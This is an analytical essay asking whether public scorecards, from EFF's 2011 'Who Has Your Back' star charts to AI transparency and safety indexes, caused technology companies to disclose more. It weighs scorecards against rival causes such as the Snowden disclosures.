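# Do public scorecards make technology companies disclose more? From "Who Has Your Back" to the AI Safety Index

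## What these scorecards rate and how their influence could be shown

In a technology scorecard, an outside organization rates named companies against fixed criteria and publishes the results. Advocacy groups have issued scorecards since 2011, and university researchers joined them later. The early ones rated how internet companies respond when a government demands a user's data. Later ones covered encryption, the removal of users' posts and, from 2023, the development of artificial intelligence. Each question on which a company is rated is called a criterion, or indicator. Results come as stars, percentages or letter grades, and a scorecard that lists companies in order is usually called an index or ranking. Scorecard makers want companies to adopt better practices and to tell the public more. Companies have often done both after a scorecard appeared, but it is much harder to establish whether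 the scorecard was the reason.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, published its first scorecard, *Who Has Your Back?* (2011), in April of that year. It gave a dozen internet companies gold stars and half-stars for telling users about government demands, publishing figures on those demands, and defending users' privacy in the courts and in Congress. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), a project that Rebecca MacKinnon founded, bases its criteria on international human rights standards. MacKinnon's *Holding the “sovereigns of cyberspace” accountable* (2015) describes RDR's first index, which gave percentage scores to 16 internet and telecommunications companies on 31 indicators. The newest edition (Ranking Digital Rights, 2026), launched in June, covers 12 telecommunications companies.

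The Santa Clara Principles are a standard and contain no scores. A coalition of organisations, advocates and academics wrote them in May 2018. They say that a platform should publish how many posts it takes down and how many accounts it suspends, notify the people affected and give them a way to appeal. A scorer can use such a standard as criteria, as New America's *Assessing YouTube, Facebook and Twitter's Content Takedown Policies* (2019) did. The Open Technology Institute, the branch of the Washington think tank that carried out the assessment, had belonged to the coalition.

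Two of the AI scorecards matter most. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team led from Stanford University began in October 2023, counts how many of 100 pieces of information a company makes public about its main general-purpose model (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers safety practices more broadly. For this index, seven outside experts gave letter grades to nine frontier AI developers, meaning companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

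### Disclosure, policy and conduct

A company's conduct can differ from its policies and from what it tells the public. It may protect its users well without publishing anything about it, or ignore an admirable rule that it has published. EFF's first chart drew on examples of conduct, policy and disclosure. A disclosure is a company's public statement of a policy, a practice or figures about its conduct. For example, EFF praised Google for publishing reports on how often it gave user data to governments. A transparency report is a disclosure, published regularly, of how many government or other requests a company received and how it answered them. Twitter had a policy of telling users when a government sought their data, and its conduct during the WikiLeaks investigation had followed that policy.

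Scorers tend to favour disclosure because they can see it. In *Elements of Successful Ranking Systems*, a set of recommendations for RDR, Diamond wrote that "Talk is, however, arguably cheap" and urged scorers to rate how companies carry out their policies. He pointed to EFF, which gave credit for defending users in court as well as for written terms, and to the Access to Medicine Index, which rates drug companies and gives performance 40 per cent of the weight. Diamond also recognised that conduct is difficult to rate, because a small company, or one in a country whose government makes few demands, may never have had a demand to resist. Its score for conduct would then depend partly on luck.

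RDR faced the opposite criticism, that it rated only disclosure and missed what went on inside the companies. MacKinnon replied that disclosure is the least society should demand, because without it outsiders have little to hold a company to, and that finding hidden practices is a job for investigators such as the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but under it an improved score shows only that a company now discloses more.

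The AI Safety Index mixes the two. Its grades for current harms draw on benchmark results and incident records, while its grades for safety frameworks rest on published documents. A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Developers also revise their frameworks after they have been graded. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions and found that developers' own accounts of their revisions left out 64 per cent of the material changes on a strict reading and 30 per cent on a lenient one.

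An endorsement is even weaker evidence, because it is only a company's public statement that it supports a set of principles, and the company risks little until someone checks whether it follows them. Twelve platforms, including Facebook, Google and Twitter, endorsed the Santa Clara Principles, but the coalition behind them reports that very few companies have fully met the demands.

### From score to company decision

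Scorers agree on the main steps by which a score is supposed to change a company. The process starts when the scorer announces its criteria, before it scores anyone, and for some companies that may be enough. Ranking Digital Rights' (RDR) *Theory and Strategy* (2015) reports that company staff interviewed by its researchers were at first puzzled that their work had anything to do with human rights, and that some of the remedies were easy, such as translating a group-wide policy into the language of the country where a subsidiary operates. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which scores companies on sustainability and housed RDR for two years, considers this kind of learning the most direct route to change. Its *Theory of Change* adds two others, outside pressure and the setting of norms.

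The scorer then consults the company. In 2011 this was informal. EFF printed an address for corrections, and three days after the launch it raised Google to a full star for defending privacy in court, after talking to the company and reading its brief in an earlier case. By 2015 the talks took months. EFF reported that practices had improved during them, and that Amazon had issued its first transparency report only days before the new scorecard came out. The Stanford-led team went further, sending companies their draft scores to rebut in 2023 and asking them in 2024 to write the reports on which it would score them. Wan and colleagues list engagement with companies as one of the five steps of their method, with the stated aim of improving disclosure bit by bit.

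Consultation gives a company a private chance to act before the result is published, but also some influence over that result. Diamond warned that too much company input could turn a ranking into a public-relations tool for the most active firms. Ranking Digital Rights' *RDR embraces autonomy and community power* says that the role of the project's staff in such talks is not to "facilitate transparency washing". Companies can also decline to make the changes they are asked for. EFF had pressed Google and Twitter for more than a year to promise users notice of government requests once a gag order or emergency had ended, and in 2015 neither had done so.

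Once a scorecard is published, other people can use it. Ranking Digital Rights' *Our Theory of Change* names investors, who may use the scores in deciding what to buy or what to ask of management; activists, who cite them in campaigns; lawmakers, who may borrow the criteria for regulation; and researchers, who can test whether a company does what its policy promises. Journalists spread the results to users and voters; a typical example is Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), on that summer's AI Safety Index. Rival companies read the coverage too. *Introduction: The Power of Global Performance Indicators* (Kelley and Simmons, 2019), a study of rankings of states, argues that such rankings work mainly through repeated comparison, which plays on a government's concern for its reputation. The same could hold for a company that expects to appear beside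 its competitors again next year.

The last step takes place inside the company, out of public view. Employees who already wanted better practices told researchers at Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) that they needed empirical evidence to convince senior officials. A low score provides some, and RDR expected an unfavourable comparison with a competitor to be especially persuasive. On this account, a scorecard strengthens the case of employees who already agree with the scorer, so it should work best where such employees exist and have access to decision-makers.

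The scorers wrote this theory themselves, and it can fail in practice. For Ranking Digital Rights' *Using Data to Support Social Movements*, Lauren Kogen of Temple University interviewed 14 civil society organisations about the RDR index. They liked the idea of citing its data, but many did not know how to use it. An edition holds tens of thousands of data points, and the organisations had small, overworked staffs. The theory expects activists to use the data to put pressure on companies, which they cannot do if they cannot find the figures they need.

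### Why a rise in scores is weak evidence

When scores go up, the scorecard is one of several possible explanations. A rival cause is any other event or pressure that could have produced the same change.

Scorecards often rate practices that were already spreading. New America's *Getting Internet Companies To Do The Right Thing* traces how three practices, including transparency reporting, began at one company and spread to nearly all the large ones. Scorers tend to adopt a criterion early in that process, after one company has shown that the practice is possible. In its 2011 criterion on government requests, EFF told companies to publish reports "like Google does". Google had therefore acted before EFF scored the practice, and other companies might have followed Google without being scored.

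Outside events can also push all companies to change at once. New America's *Key Lessons*, which summarises the same three histories, calls scorecards "perhaps the most consistently successful tactic" that advocates used. But it lists them alongside hacking crises, Google's example, Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US surveillance, pressure from senators and regulators, and new technical standards. The three histories don't separate the effect of scorecards from the effects of these other factors. All three practices succeeded, so the comparison includes no case in which advocates scored companies and nothing happened. The judgement is informed opinion from people who watched the changes closely, but it comes from an interested party, since the institute that made it is itself an advocate and had ties to RDR.

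Legal requirements are an increasingly important alternative explanation for why companies disclose more. According to the Future of Life Institute, five AI developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. If those frameworks earn better grades, the improvement could be due more to the deadlines than to earlier grades.

Average scores can change because the scoring method changed, even when the companies' behavior did not. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The indicators stayed the same between the first two editions, but in 2024 companies could submit previously unpublished information, and the number of companies rose from 10 to 14. For 2025, Wan and colleagues rewrote many indicators and added new companies, and several companies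 sent no report. Developers did disclose new information in 2024 and withdraw some in 2025, but the averages alone don't show how much of the change this explains. Wan and colleagues also found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so a score partly reflects how much work a company was willing to put into the assessment.

Another difficulty is the ceiling effect, in which a criterion no longer distinguishes companies once nearly all of them meet it. EFF responded in 2015 by combining the main principles of its earlier reports into a single star and adding four harder categories. That made sense for a campaign, but it means that stars awarded before and after 2015 measure different things.

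In paper compliance, a company meets a criterion by publishing a policy without changing its conduct to match. The scorecard may well have caused the company to publish the policy, but it would be a mistake to credit it with anything more.

### Four questions for each case

A claim that a scorecard influenced a company is more believable if the change followed the score, if unrated companies did not change too, if people inside the company credit the score, and if the company changed its conduct as well as its published text.

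The timing of a disclosure can rule out a scorecard's influence but rarely proves it. Timing should be measured from when the company learns of the criteria, because a scorer who consults companies well will see some changes before the scorecard is published. Amazon's first transparency report fits this pattern, but its timing is equally consistent with Amazon having been preparing the report for other reasons.

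Similar companies that were never rated, or were rated later, can serve as a comparison group for estimating what would have happened without the scorecard. Suppose that the share of rated companies with a transparency report rises from 20 to 60 per cent in three years, while among similar unrated companies it rises from 10 to 40 per cent. The scorecard's estimated effect is the difference between the two gains, 10 percentage points. Researchers have made such comparisons for ratings in other fields, but the method suits technology scorecards poorly. Scorers choose the largest and best-known companies, which also face more pressure from other sources, and this exaggerates the scorecard's apparent effect. A scorecard can also influence unrated companies, which hides part of its effect. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Our Impact*, an evaluator interviewed company representatives for the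 organisation in 2018, and four companies outside its index said that it had influenced them or that they were likely to use it within three years. That answer combines past influence with future intentions, but any of the four that had already changed because of the index would make the comparison less reliable.

Insiders can describe the one step that outsiders cannot observe, which is how a company decides to change. In the same evaluation, eight of 12 company representatives confirmed that their companies had made changes to fit RDR's indicators better. This is among the more direct evidence available for any technology scorecard. Still, the people who agree to an interview are likely to be those who deal with the scorer and value its work, and they may not know what influenced the executives above them. Larger surveys can reduce the first of these problems. In *When Do Global Performance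 Assessments Influence Policy Behavior?*, Parks and Masaki used answers from 1,788 government officials to study which assessments influence governments. No technology scorecard has testimony on that scale.

Evidence about conduct has to come from sources other than the document that earned the score, such as court records, the notices users received, or tests by outside researchers. Scorecards seldom collect this evidence, and companies control much of it. Where it is missing, even a well-documented influence may be limited to disclosure. A company that starts publishing its figures on government requests gives the public more information, but it may still hand over as much data as before.

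## 2011 to 2013: the Electronic Frontier Foundation's first star charts

EFF published its first chart on 11 April 2011 beside a petition. The petition called on a dozen large internet companies to stand with their users when a government wanted their data, and the chart showed how each company was doing. EFF called this "a race to the top" and promised to update the page as companies changed their practices. A second edition followed in May 2012 and a third on 30 April 2013. About five weeks later, the Snowden disclosures began and many more companies started to publish figures, so the first three editions show what happened before that pressure.

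### Google's figures and Twitter's court order

The Google reports that EFF held up as a model began on 20 April 2010, when the company launched an online tool that showed, country by country, how many government requests for user data or content removal it had received in the second half of 2009. Google (2010) said it did this because it believed more transparency would lead to less censorship, and it hoped other technology companies would take similar steps. The first figures covered only criminal investigations and left out how often Google complied, according to the Associated Press's *Google discloses demands for censorship, user data* (2010). Advocates may have contributed to Google's decision. Ozer (2010), in *Google Announces New Tool To Track Information Requests From Governments*, wrote that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had for years been calling on Google and other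 companies to disclose such information.

EFF's other model was Twitter. In December 2010 a US magistrate judge ordered the company to produce records on three people of interest to the government's investigation of WikiLeaks, as EPIC's *In re Twitter Order Pursuant to 2703(d)* recounts. A gag order barred Twitter from telling them. Twitter objected, the judge lifted part of the secrecy within days, and the company warned the three that it would respond in ten days unless they began legal proceedings. The San Francisco Bay Guardian traced the scorecard campaign to this case. EFF and the ACLU represented one of the three, the Icelandic parliamentarian Birgitta Jonsdottir, and EFF (2011) described the case before asking readers to sign the petition. A month before the chart appeared, the court ruled that the government could collect the records anyway. Twitter had still given its users a chance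 to fight the order, and in the chart's first column EFF asked other companies to promise their users the same chance.

### What earned a star

The chart had four columns: notice to users, openness about government requests, defence of privacy in court, and defence of privacy in Congress. A half-star meant a step in the right direction. In the openness column, a company earned half a star for publishing the number of requests and half for publishing its law-enforcement guidelines, which tell police what legal papers it requires before it hands over data. At the launch, only Google published figures and only Twitter published guidelines, according to an EFF article that Common Dreams carried. To earn the Congress star, a company had to join Digital Due Process, a coalition of companies and advocacy groups that wanted to modernise a 1986 surveillance law.

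Some of these stars were much harder to earn than others. A company that promised to notify users had to do so in every later case, including the awkward ones, and a company had to count the requests it received before it could publish a figure. Publishing guidelines was easier, because many companies already had them but kept them private. EFF and a law clinic at Berkeley had obtained several, including those of Facebook, Myspace and Yahoo, by suing government agencies. Joining a coalition took little more than a signature.

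*When the Government Comes Knocking, Who Has Your Back?* (Hofmann, Reitman and Cohn, 2012), the second edition, kept the four columns and widened the chart to 18 companies. EFF read each company's terms of service, privacy policy and any published guidelines, looked at its record in court and checked whether it belonged to the coalition. EFF then sent the company its conclusions and invited evidence of better practices. The 2013 edition used the same procedure but had six criteria, each worth a full star. EFF split the transparency column into its two parts and added a requirement that companies insist on a warrant before giving the government the content of users' messages.

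Eleven of the 18 companies met the warrant criterion in 2013, its first year. Facebook's policy, which the company had described to the San Francisco Bay Guardian in 2011, had partly inspired the criterion. EFF still counted the warrant stars as gains. It credited Microsoft with three new stars in 2013 and Twitter with two, including one each for the new warrant criterion.

A company could also raise its score by writing to EFF. Comcast earned its first star in 2012 by pointing out that it had challenged a tax-service subpoena in 2003. The 2013 edition initially gave Myspace no stars, as in both earlier years. Within two weeks the company had shown EFF that its guidelines were already public and required a warrant, and that it had resisted an overbroad request in court, and its score rose to three stars. These corrections made the chart more accurate, but the chart didn't distinguish new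 practices from old ones that EFF had just learned about. Some errors went uncorrected. In September 2011 EFF named Comcast as a member of Digital Due Process, yet neither the 2012 nor the 2013 edition credited Comcast with membership.

### The first five months

EFF kept a dated log of changes on the 2011 page, and the four entries after the launch allow a small test of the scorecard's influence. On 14 April, EFF gave Google a full star for its court record, based on a brief from several years earlier in which the company had relied mostly on arguments other than privacy. On 20 April, the ACLU started a parallel campaign. On 6 June, EFF added Dropbox, which EFF supporters had chosen in a vote, and gave it no stars. Only the last entry, on 22 September, records companies doing something new. Apple and Dropbox had joined Digital Due Process, and each received a star.

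EFF announced that Apple and Dropbox had agreed to one of its requests by joining the coalition. The timing is consistent with the chart having influenced them, especially Dropbox, which had entered it with no stars three months before. But EFF was a member of the coalition, which had been campaigning since the spring of 2010 and had its own reasons to want Apple as a member. Joining also gave neither company's users any new information or protection. By May 2012 Dropbox had gone further, promising to notify users and publishing both figures and guidelines, while Apple still had only its coalition star in April 2013.

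In those five months, no company on the chart earned credit for a new promise to notify users, new figures or new guidelines. This is only weak evidence against the scorecard, since five months is a short time for a large company to start counting requests across many products. When Microsoft published its figures, it lacked some for Skype because Skype had not kept its records in the right form.

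### The 2012 and 2013 results

In 2012, Sonic.net, a small internet provider in California, became the first company to receive all four stars. Twitter had three and a half. Computerworld's *Online services increased their effort to protect user data, EFF says* reported that Google still had two full stars and two half stars. Facebook rose to one and a half. Foursquare, Myspace, Skype and Verizon had none, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Rating online transparency*.

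In the press release, EFF (2012) pointed to a big increase in companies promising to notify users, and its legal director, Cindy Cohn, thought the promise was becoming an industry standard. Dropbox, LinkedIn, Sonic.net and the cloud storage firm SpiderOak had newly earned that star. The last three were on the chart for the first time, and Dropbox had joined it only the year before. None of the original dozen companies had joined Twitter in making the promise, so much of the apparent spread came from EFF's choice of which companies to add.

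Two of the newcomers, Sonic.net and SpiderOak, had asked EFF to rate them, and both published figures on government requests in the weeks before the new edition came out. North Bay Business Journal (2012) reported that Sonic.net's transparency report and legal-process policy were both its first. The scorecard may well have influenced when Sonic.net published them, but it is less likely to be the source of the company's convictions, because Sonic.net had already gone to court in 2011 against a secret order in the WikiLeaks investigation (it lost, and had to hand over email addresses). A scorecard is good advertising for a small company that expects to come first, which gives it an incentive to disclose, but this incentive works best on companies that are already inclined to do so.

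The 2013 edition again covered 18 companies. The blogging services Tumblr and WordPress replaced Skype, which EFF now counted under its owner Microsoft, and Loopt, a location service that another firm had bought. Twitter and Sonic.net earned all six stars. After the Myspace corrections, Verizon was the only company with none. Seven companies received credit for law-enforcement guidelines for the first time: Comcast, Foursquare, Google, Microsoft, SpiderOak, Tumblr and WordPress.

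Foursquare improved the most. In 2012 Hofmann and colleagues had singled it out as a disappointment because it held sensitive location data and followed none of the recommended practices. Eleven months later it had promised to notify users, published guidelines, joined the coalition and met the new warrant criterion. Of all the cases in the three editions, this one probably most strongly suggests that a poor score led a company to change, though the evidence would be stronger if someone at Foursquare had explained the decision.

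Google's promise to notify users, by contrast, became weaker. For two years Google had held only a half-star in that column because the promise appeared only in a blog post and a hard-to-find FAQ. By April 2013 it had put the promise into an official policy, as EFF had wanted, but the policy now promised notice "when appropriate". EFF judged the phrase too vague and withdrew the half-star. Google's total still rose that year because it gained stars for its guidelines and for requiring warrants.

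### How much had changed before June 2013

The totals are hard to compare across editions because EFF added companies and criteria. The table below therefore counts how many of the original dozen companies had each practice that EFF rated in all three editions. The 2013 figures include the Myspace corrections and are out of 11 companies, because Skype had become part of Microsoft. The last column gives the count for the whole chart.

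| Practice | April 2011 (of 12) | May 2012 (of 12) | May 2013 (of 11) | Whole chart, May 2013 (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes figures on government requests | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Publishes law-enforcement guidelines | 1 | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| Promises to notify users | 1, plus Google's half-star | 1, plus Google's half-star | 1 | 7 |
| Belongs to Digital Due Process | 5 | 7 | 7 | 14 |

Among these companies, the easier practices spread but the most demanding one did not. Publishing guidelines spread the most, from one company to six, although Myspace had published its own earlier and EFF had missed them. The case for the scorecard's influence is also strongest for guidelines. Google, the usual model for the industry, published its guidelines only after Twitter, Facebook and several smaller firms, so its example cannot explain the early adopters. EFF had been publicly demanding guidelines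 and naming the companies that withheld them. Its lawsuit may also have helped, since companies had little to gain by withholding guidelines that their critics already had.

Rival explanations are stronger for transparency reports. EFF's scorecard, a court order and Google's example may all have contributed to Twitter's first, published on 2 July 2012. EFF's second edition had come out a month earlier, and Twitter had lacked only request figures for a perfect score, which suggests a response to EFF. A court had also just ordered Twitter to hand over the data of Malcolm Harris, an Occupy Wall Street protester whom it had tried to defend. *Twitter Transparency Report* (Kessel, 2012) named Google's work as the inspiration and did not mention EFF, but companies have little reason to credit a critic in their own announcements, so the omission does not rule out EFF's influence.

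Microsoft's first report came out in March 2013, about six weeks before the third edition. It disclosed 75,378 requests from law enforcement in 2012, of which 2.1 per cent had led Microsoft to hand over the content of users' communications. Smith (2013), in *Microsoft Releases 2012 Law Enforcement Requests Report*, cited growing public interest and the examples of Google and Twitter. In January, advocates had also sent Microsoft an open letter demanding a report on Skype. Nadim Kobeissi led the effort and EFF joined it. When EFF published the letter, it presented the effort as part of the same push for transparency as the scorecard, and in March it described Microsoft's report as an answer to the letter. That supports the view that advocacy influenced Microsoft, but a letter to one company about one product is a different tactic from a star chart.

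Microsoft also published rough figures on national security letters, a few weeks after Google had done so. These letters are secret FBI demands that usually forbid the recipient to mention them. None of EFF's stars required such figures. The two companies were evidently watching each other, and they could have kept doing so without a scorecard.

When the third edition appeared, EFF (2013) quoted its lawyer Marcia Hofmann as saying, prematurely, that transparency reports had become "an industry standard practice among major technology companies" since the scorecard began. Seven of the 18 companies published figures, and four of these were Dropbox, LinkedIn, Sonic.net and SpiderOak. Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Yahoo published none, nor did the three large internet providers, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon. EFF had pressed Facebook for figures since 2011, and Facebook had responded only with guidelines.

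Two years of stars had probably hastened the publication of guidelines and given a few willing companies a reason to disclose more, but they had not led most of the largest companies to publish figures or promise to notify users of data requests. The phone companies were the most serious gap. According to GISWatch's *Transparency reporting*, US mobile phone providers complied with 1.3 million requests for user data in 2011, many times the number that Microsoft received worldwide the following year. In April 2013, AT&T had one star, for belonging to the coalition, and Verizon had earned none since the first chart.

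## 2013 to 2017: the Snowden disclosures and the spread of transparency reports

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish classified documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, and that Verizon was one of the companies ordered to supply them. On 6 June the Guardian and the Washington Post reported that a programme called PRISM let the agency tap into the servers of nine US internet companies, including Apple and Google. Apple denied this, but the companies could do little to disprove the report because the government restricted what they could publish about national security demands.

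The companies had a commercial reason to respond. Harvard Law School, reporting on later research into transparency reports, describes companies scrambling to rebuild lost trust, and New America's *Case Study #3*, which traces the practice from 2010, describes a crisis in consumer confidence. According to EFF, European regulators also grew hesitant about American companies that brought American privacy policies with them. None of these accounts gives a figure for lost sales. Still, a transparency report could now help a company whose customers suspected it of giving the government everything, because the report could show how many requests the company had refused.

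Ryan Budish, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Center, saw companies' attitudes change. He and his colleagues had started asking companies about transparency reports before the disclosures, and he told Harvard Law School that many of them "were not particularly excited" about the idea. By early 2016 about 50 US companies had published one. But the government had also relaxed its rules in January 2014, allowing companies to give the number of national security letters or surveillance-court orders they received in bands of 1,000, or in bands of 250 if they combined every kind of national security demand. That change is a competing explanation for the spread of reports, though it grew out of the political fight that the disclosures had started.

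### The 2014 edition

EFF published the fourth edition of "Who Has Your Back" in May 2014. Of the 26 companies on the chart, 20 published transparency reports, up from seven of 18 a year earlier, and nine earned all six stars, up from two. Apple rose to six stars after three years with one. Facebook, which had earned one star, then one and a half, then three, also reached six, as did Microsoft and Yahoo. AT&T, Comcast and Verizon published their first transparency reports. CREDO Mobile, a small phone network new to the chart, had published one before any of them. Verizon disclosed that it had received about 14,500 warrants for stored content in a year.

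EFF wrote that the changes "were likely a reaction to the releases of the last year", and its activism director, Rainey Reitman, said in EFF's press release that the leaks appeared to have prompted dozens of companies to improve. Campaigners have an incentive to take credit for results like these, so it deserves weight that EFF pointed to the leaks rather than its own work. The dates also fit this explanation. Facebook had resisted EFF's requests for figures since 2011 and published them later in 2013, Apple followed in November, and Comcast in March 2014.

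Some changes in the star ratings reflected little or no change in company policy. Amazon received its first star for requiring a warrant based on testimony that one of its vice presidents had given to Congress in 2010, before the first scorecard existed. Foursquare lost a star without weakening any policy, because EFF had stopped giving credit for membership in the Digital Due Process coalition and now gave it for publicly opposing mass surveillance, which Foursquare had not done.

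Apple received two of its stars for statements it had not yet published: a promise to notify users and a sentence saying it had challenged court orders in the past year. Google's improved promise to notify users was in effect but would not appear until July. EFF could credit these texts only because it had learned of them in advance, which suggests that both companies cared about the score and that the scorecard influenced at least the timing of some announcements.

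The wording of Facebook's policy on notifying users suggests that EFF's scorecard influenced the company, as well as the Snowden disclosures. In 2013 EFF had printed part of LinkedIn's notice policy as an example of a strong commitment. It included a sentence directing police to obtain a court order if they feared that notice would jeopardise an investigation. Almost the same sentence appears in Foursquare's policy and in the one that earned Facebook its first star for notice, in 2014. Facebook's lawyers may have taken the wording from either company or from EFF's page, but they could see that similar language had already earned a star. The disclosures explain why Facebook wanted to reassure its users that year, but not why it chose a promise that EFF had been requesting since 2011.

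### Ten companies from 2011 to 2015

In its 2015 edition, EFF took more credit than it had a year earlier. It wrote that the best practices of the early reports had become industry standards and that it was "proud of the role our annual report played". As evidence, EFF counted the companies that followed three baseline practices: requiring a warrant for the content of users' messages, publishing a transparency report, and publishing guidelines for law enforcement. No company followed all three in 2011, and 23 of 24 did in 2015.

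Those two counts cover different companies, because EFF had added and dropped many in between. Of the 23 companies that met the baseline in 2015, 12 had not been on the chart in 2011. Seven of those 12 (CREDO Mobile, LinkedIn, Pinterest, reddit, Slack, Sonic and Wickr) already met every baseline practice that EFF scored when they first appeared, so they raised the total without changing anything in response to a score. EFF also dropped five companies after 2014, three of which (Foursquare, the Internet Archive and Myspace) had fallen short of the baseline. If all five had stayed on the chart with their 2014 practices, 25 of 29 companies (86 per cent) would have met the baseline, compared with 96 per cent in EFF's count.

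The table removes this distortion by including only the ten companies that EFF rated in every edition from 2011 to 2015: Amazon, Apple, AT&T, Comcast, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter, Verizon and Yahoo. It shows how many of them EFF judged to have each practice.

| Practice | 2011 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes figures on government requests | 1 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Publishes law-enforcement guidelines | 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
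| Requires a warrant for content | not scored | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| All three of the above | not scored | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Promises to notify users | 1, plus Google's half-star | 1 | 6 | 4, under a stricter rule |
| *Whole chart: all three baseline practices* | *not scored* | *7 of 18* | *17 of 26* | *23 of 24* |

Between 2013 and 2015 the share of companies meeting the baseline grew from 39 to 96 per cent on the whole chart, and from 30 to 100 per cent among these ten. Changes to the list therefore explain none of the increase. If anything, they reduced the overall increase, because many of the smaller companies on the 2013 chart had adopted the practices early.

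Changes to the criteria affect the comparison with 2011 more. EFF did not score warrants that year, so companies that already required them, such as Facebook, received no credit. This problem does not affect the other two practices, publishing figures and publishing guidelines, because EFF scored them from the beginning. None of the ten companies did both in 2011, but three did in 2013, nine in 2014 and all ten in 2015.

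The best evidence that the Snowden disclosures mattered is how much faster companies began to publish figures on government requests afterward. Two of the ten companies began in the scorecard's first two years, and six began in the following year. EFF had asked for the same figures each time, so the scorecard alone cannot explain the sudden increase. It may still have made companies more responsive to the Snowden disclosures, since EFF had already named the practice and could show which competitors had adopted it.

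### Unrated companies and New America's account

Many companies published transparency reports without having a score on EFF's chart to improve. *The Transparency Reporting Toolkit* (Woolery, Budish and Bankston, 2016) surveyed the reports that 43 US internet and telecom companies had published by July 2015. Seventeen of these companies, including AOL, Cisco, GitHub and Kickstarter, had never appeared on the chart. The survey left out companies without a report, so it cannot show whether rated companies were more likely to publish one, as we would expect if the chart was the main reason the reports spread.

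The large phone and cable companies allow a closer comparison. EFF had rated AT&T, Comcast and Verizon since 2011, but had not rated Sprint, T-Mobile or Time Warner Cable. According to New America, phone and cable companies first published detailed reports in the year after the disclosures. By July 2015 all six had published one, so the rated and unrated companies did not differ on that measure. The rating may still have led companies to publish sooner. T-Mobile released its report on 2013 and 2014 only in July 2015, more than a year after the first reports from the three rated companies. Six companies are too few to show whether the rating had an effect, and the unrated ones may have copied a standard that EFF's chart had helped to establish.

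In a 2017 case study, New America called the Snowden disclosures "obviously" the most powerful factor in the spread of transparency reports. It said that each company that published a report put pressure on its competitors, and that Verizon and AT&T raced to be the first telecom company with one. It also said that the influence of civil society groups "cannot be overestimated", and singled out EFF's scorecard for adding to the competition among companies that wanted to win back trust. It attributed part of the early spread to people changing jobs, such as former Google employees at Twitter who wanted to build on Google's work.

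These judgements are compatible with New America's description of scorecards as perhaps the most consistently successful tactic. Advocates can publish a scorecard but cannot arrange a leak from an intelligence agency, so scorecards may be their best tool even when they are a minor cause of disclosure. The case study is less reliable on how much scorecards added, because New America was close to both EFF and Ranking Digital Rights. New America's Open Technology Institute had organised the letter on encryption that earned several companies a star in EFF's 2015 edition. New America also disclosed that the institute received funding from Google, which the study praises as the company that usually moved first.

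### Harder criteria in 2015 and 2017

By 2015 companies' scores on the original criteria had little room to rise, so the new criteria EFF introduced are a better test of its influence. The most informative is the stricter rule on notifying users. In 2014 a company could earn the star by promising to tell users about government requests, with exceptions for gag orders and emergencies. From 2015 it also had to promise to tell them once the gag order or emergency had ended. EFF had announced this change while drafting the 2014 edition, giving companies more than a year to prepare because the larger ones would have to change their engineering and working procedures.

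Of the 16 companies that held the star for notice in 2014 and were rated again in 2015, 14 kept it. For 12 of the 14, the policy passage EFF quoted in 2015 includes a promise of later notice that is missing from the passage it quoted in 2014. Facebook, for example, now said that it would give "delayed notice upon expiration of a specific non-disclosure period". EFF quoted only excerpts, so some of these promises may already have been in the 2014 policies. Even so, this is the most persuasive evidence from these years that the scorecard influenced companies. The Snowden disclosures had created a general demand for openness, but EFF had asked for this particular promise and set a deadline for it, and a large group of companies then made it. However, there is no comparison with unrated companies, and nobody checked how often users received the later notice.

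Two companies, Google and Twitter, lost the star. Twitter said in its policy that it "may" tell users afterwards, which EFF judged too weak, and Google made no commitment. The criterion had grown out of Twitter's fight to notify users in the WikiLeaks case, so Twitter's loss of the star shows that even a sympathetic company could decline to go further. Amazon and the three large telecom companies had never earned the star. WhatsApp, new to the chart in 2015, had also had a full year to prepare but met none of the baseline practices. Its only star was for a statement by its parent company, Facebook, opposing government-mandated weaknesses in encryption.

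Two of the other new criteria required only disclosure. For one of them, a company had to state how long it kept deleted content and records of users' internet addresses. Even a company that kept the data forever could earn the star by saying so, and reddit earned it with a policy under which it never deleted posts from its servers by default. EFF did not always apply the rule evenly. It asked for a typical period and an upper limit, yet it gave Facebook the star and quoted a passage in which the company said only that it keeps data for as long as necessary. It refused the star to Pinterest, whose policy referred to a "commercially reasonable period". As a result, one company can earn a star that another is refused, even when users learn no more from its policy.

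The other disclosure criterion came from an investigation of Facebook. EFF had found that the company cooperated with US prisons to suspend inmates' accounts and gave officials a form for requesting this. Through a public-records request, EFF learned that Facebook had processed 74 such requests from California prison officials in 2014. None appeared in the company's transparency report. EFF therefore began to ask companies to disclose how often governments sought the removal of content or accounts. Fifteen of 24 companies received credit. Facebook and Microsoft did not, though Microsoft told EFF that it would publish these figures in September.

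By the 2017 edition, all 26 companies, including WhatsApp, met the three baseline practices. EFF kept the stricter rule on notice, which 16 companies met, and added two criteria. A company had to ensure that outside firms could not use its data to help governments with surveillance, and promise to ask a judge to review every indefinite gag order that came with a national security letter. Only 12 companies made that promise. Apple did, but Facebook, Google and Twitter did not, although all three had earned every star in 2014. Companies took public positions more readily, and 21 of the 26 had called for changes to Section 702, the law behind much of the NSA's internet surveillance. Most of these had signed the same letter.

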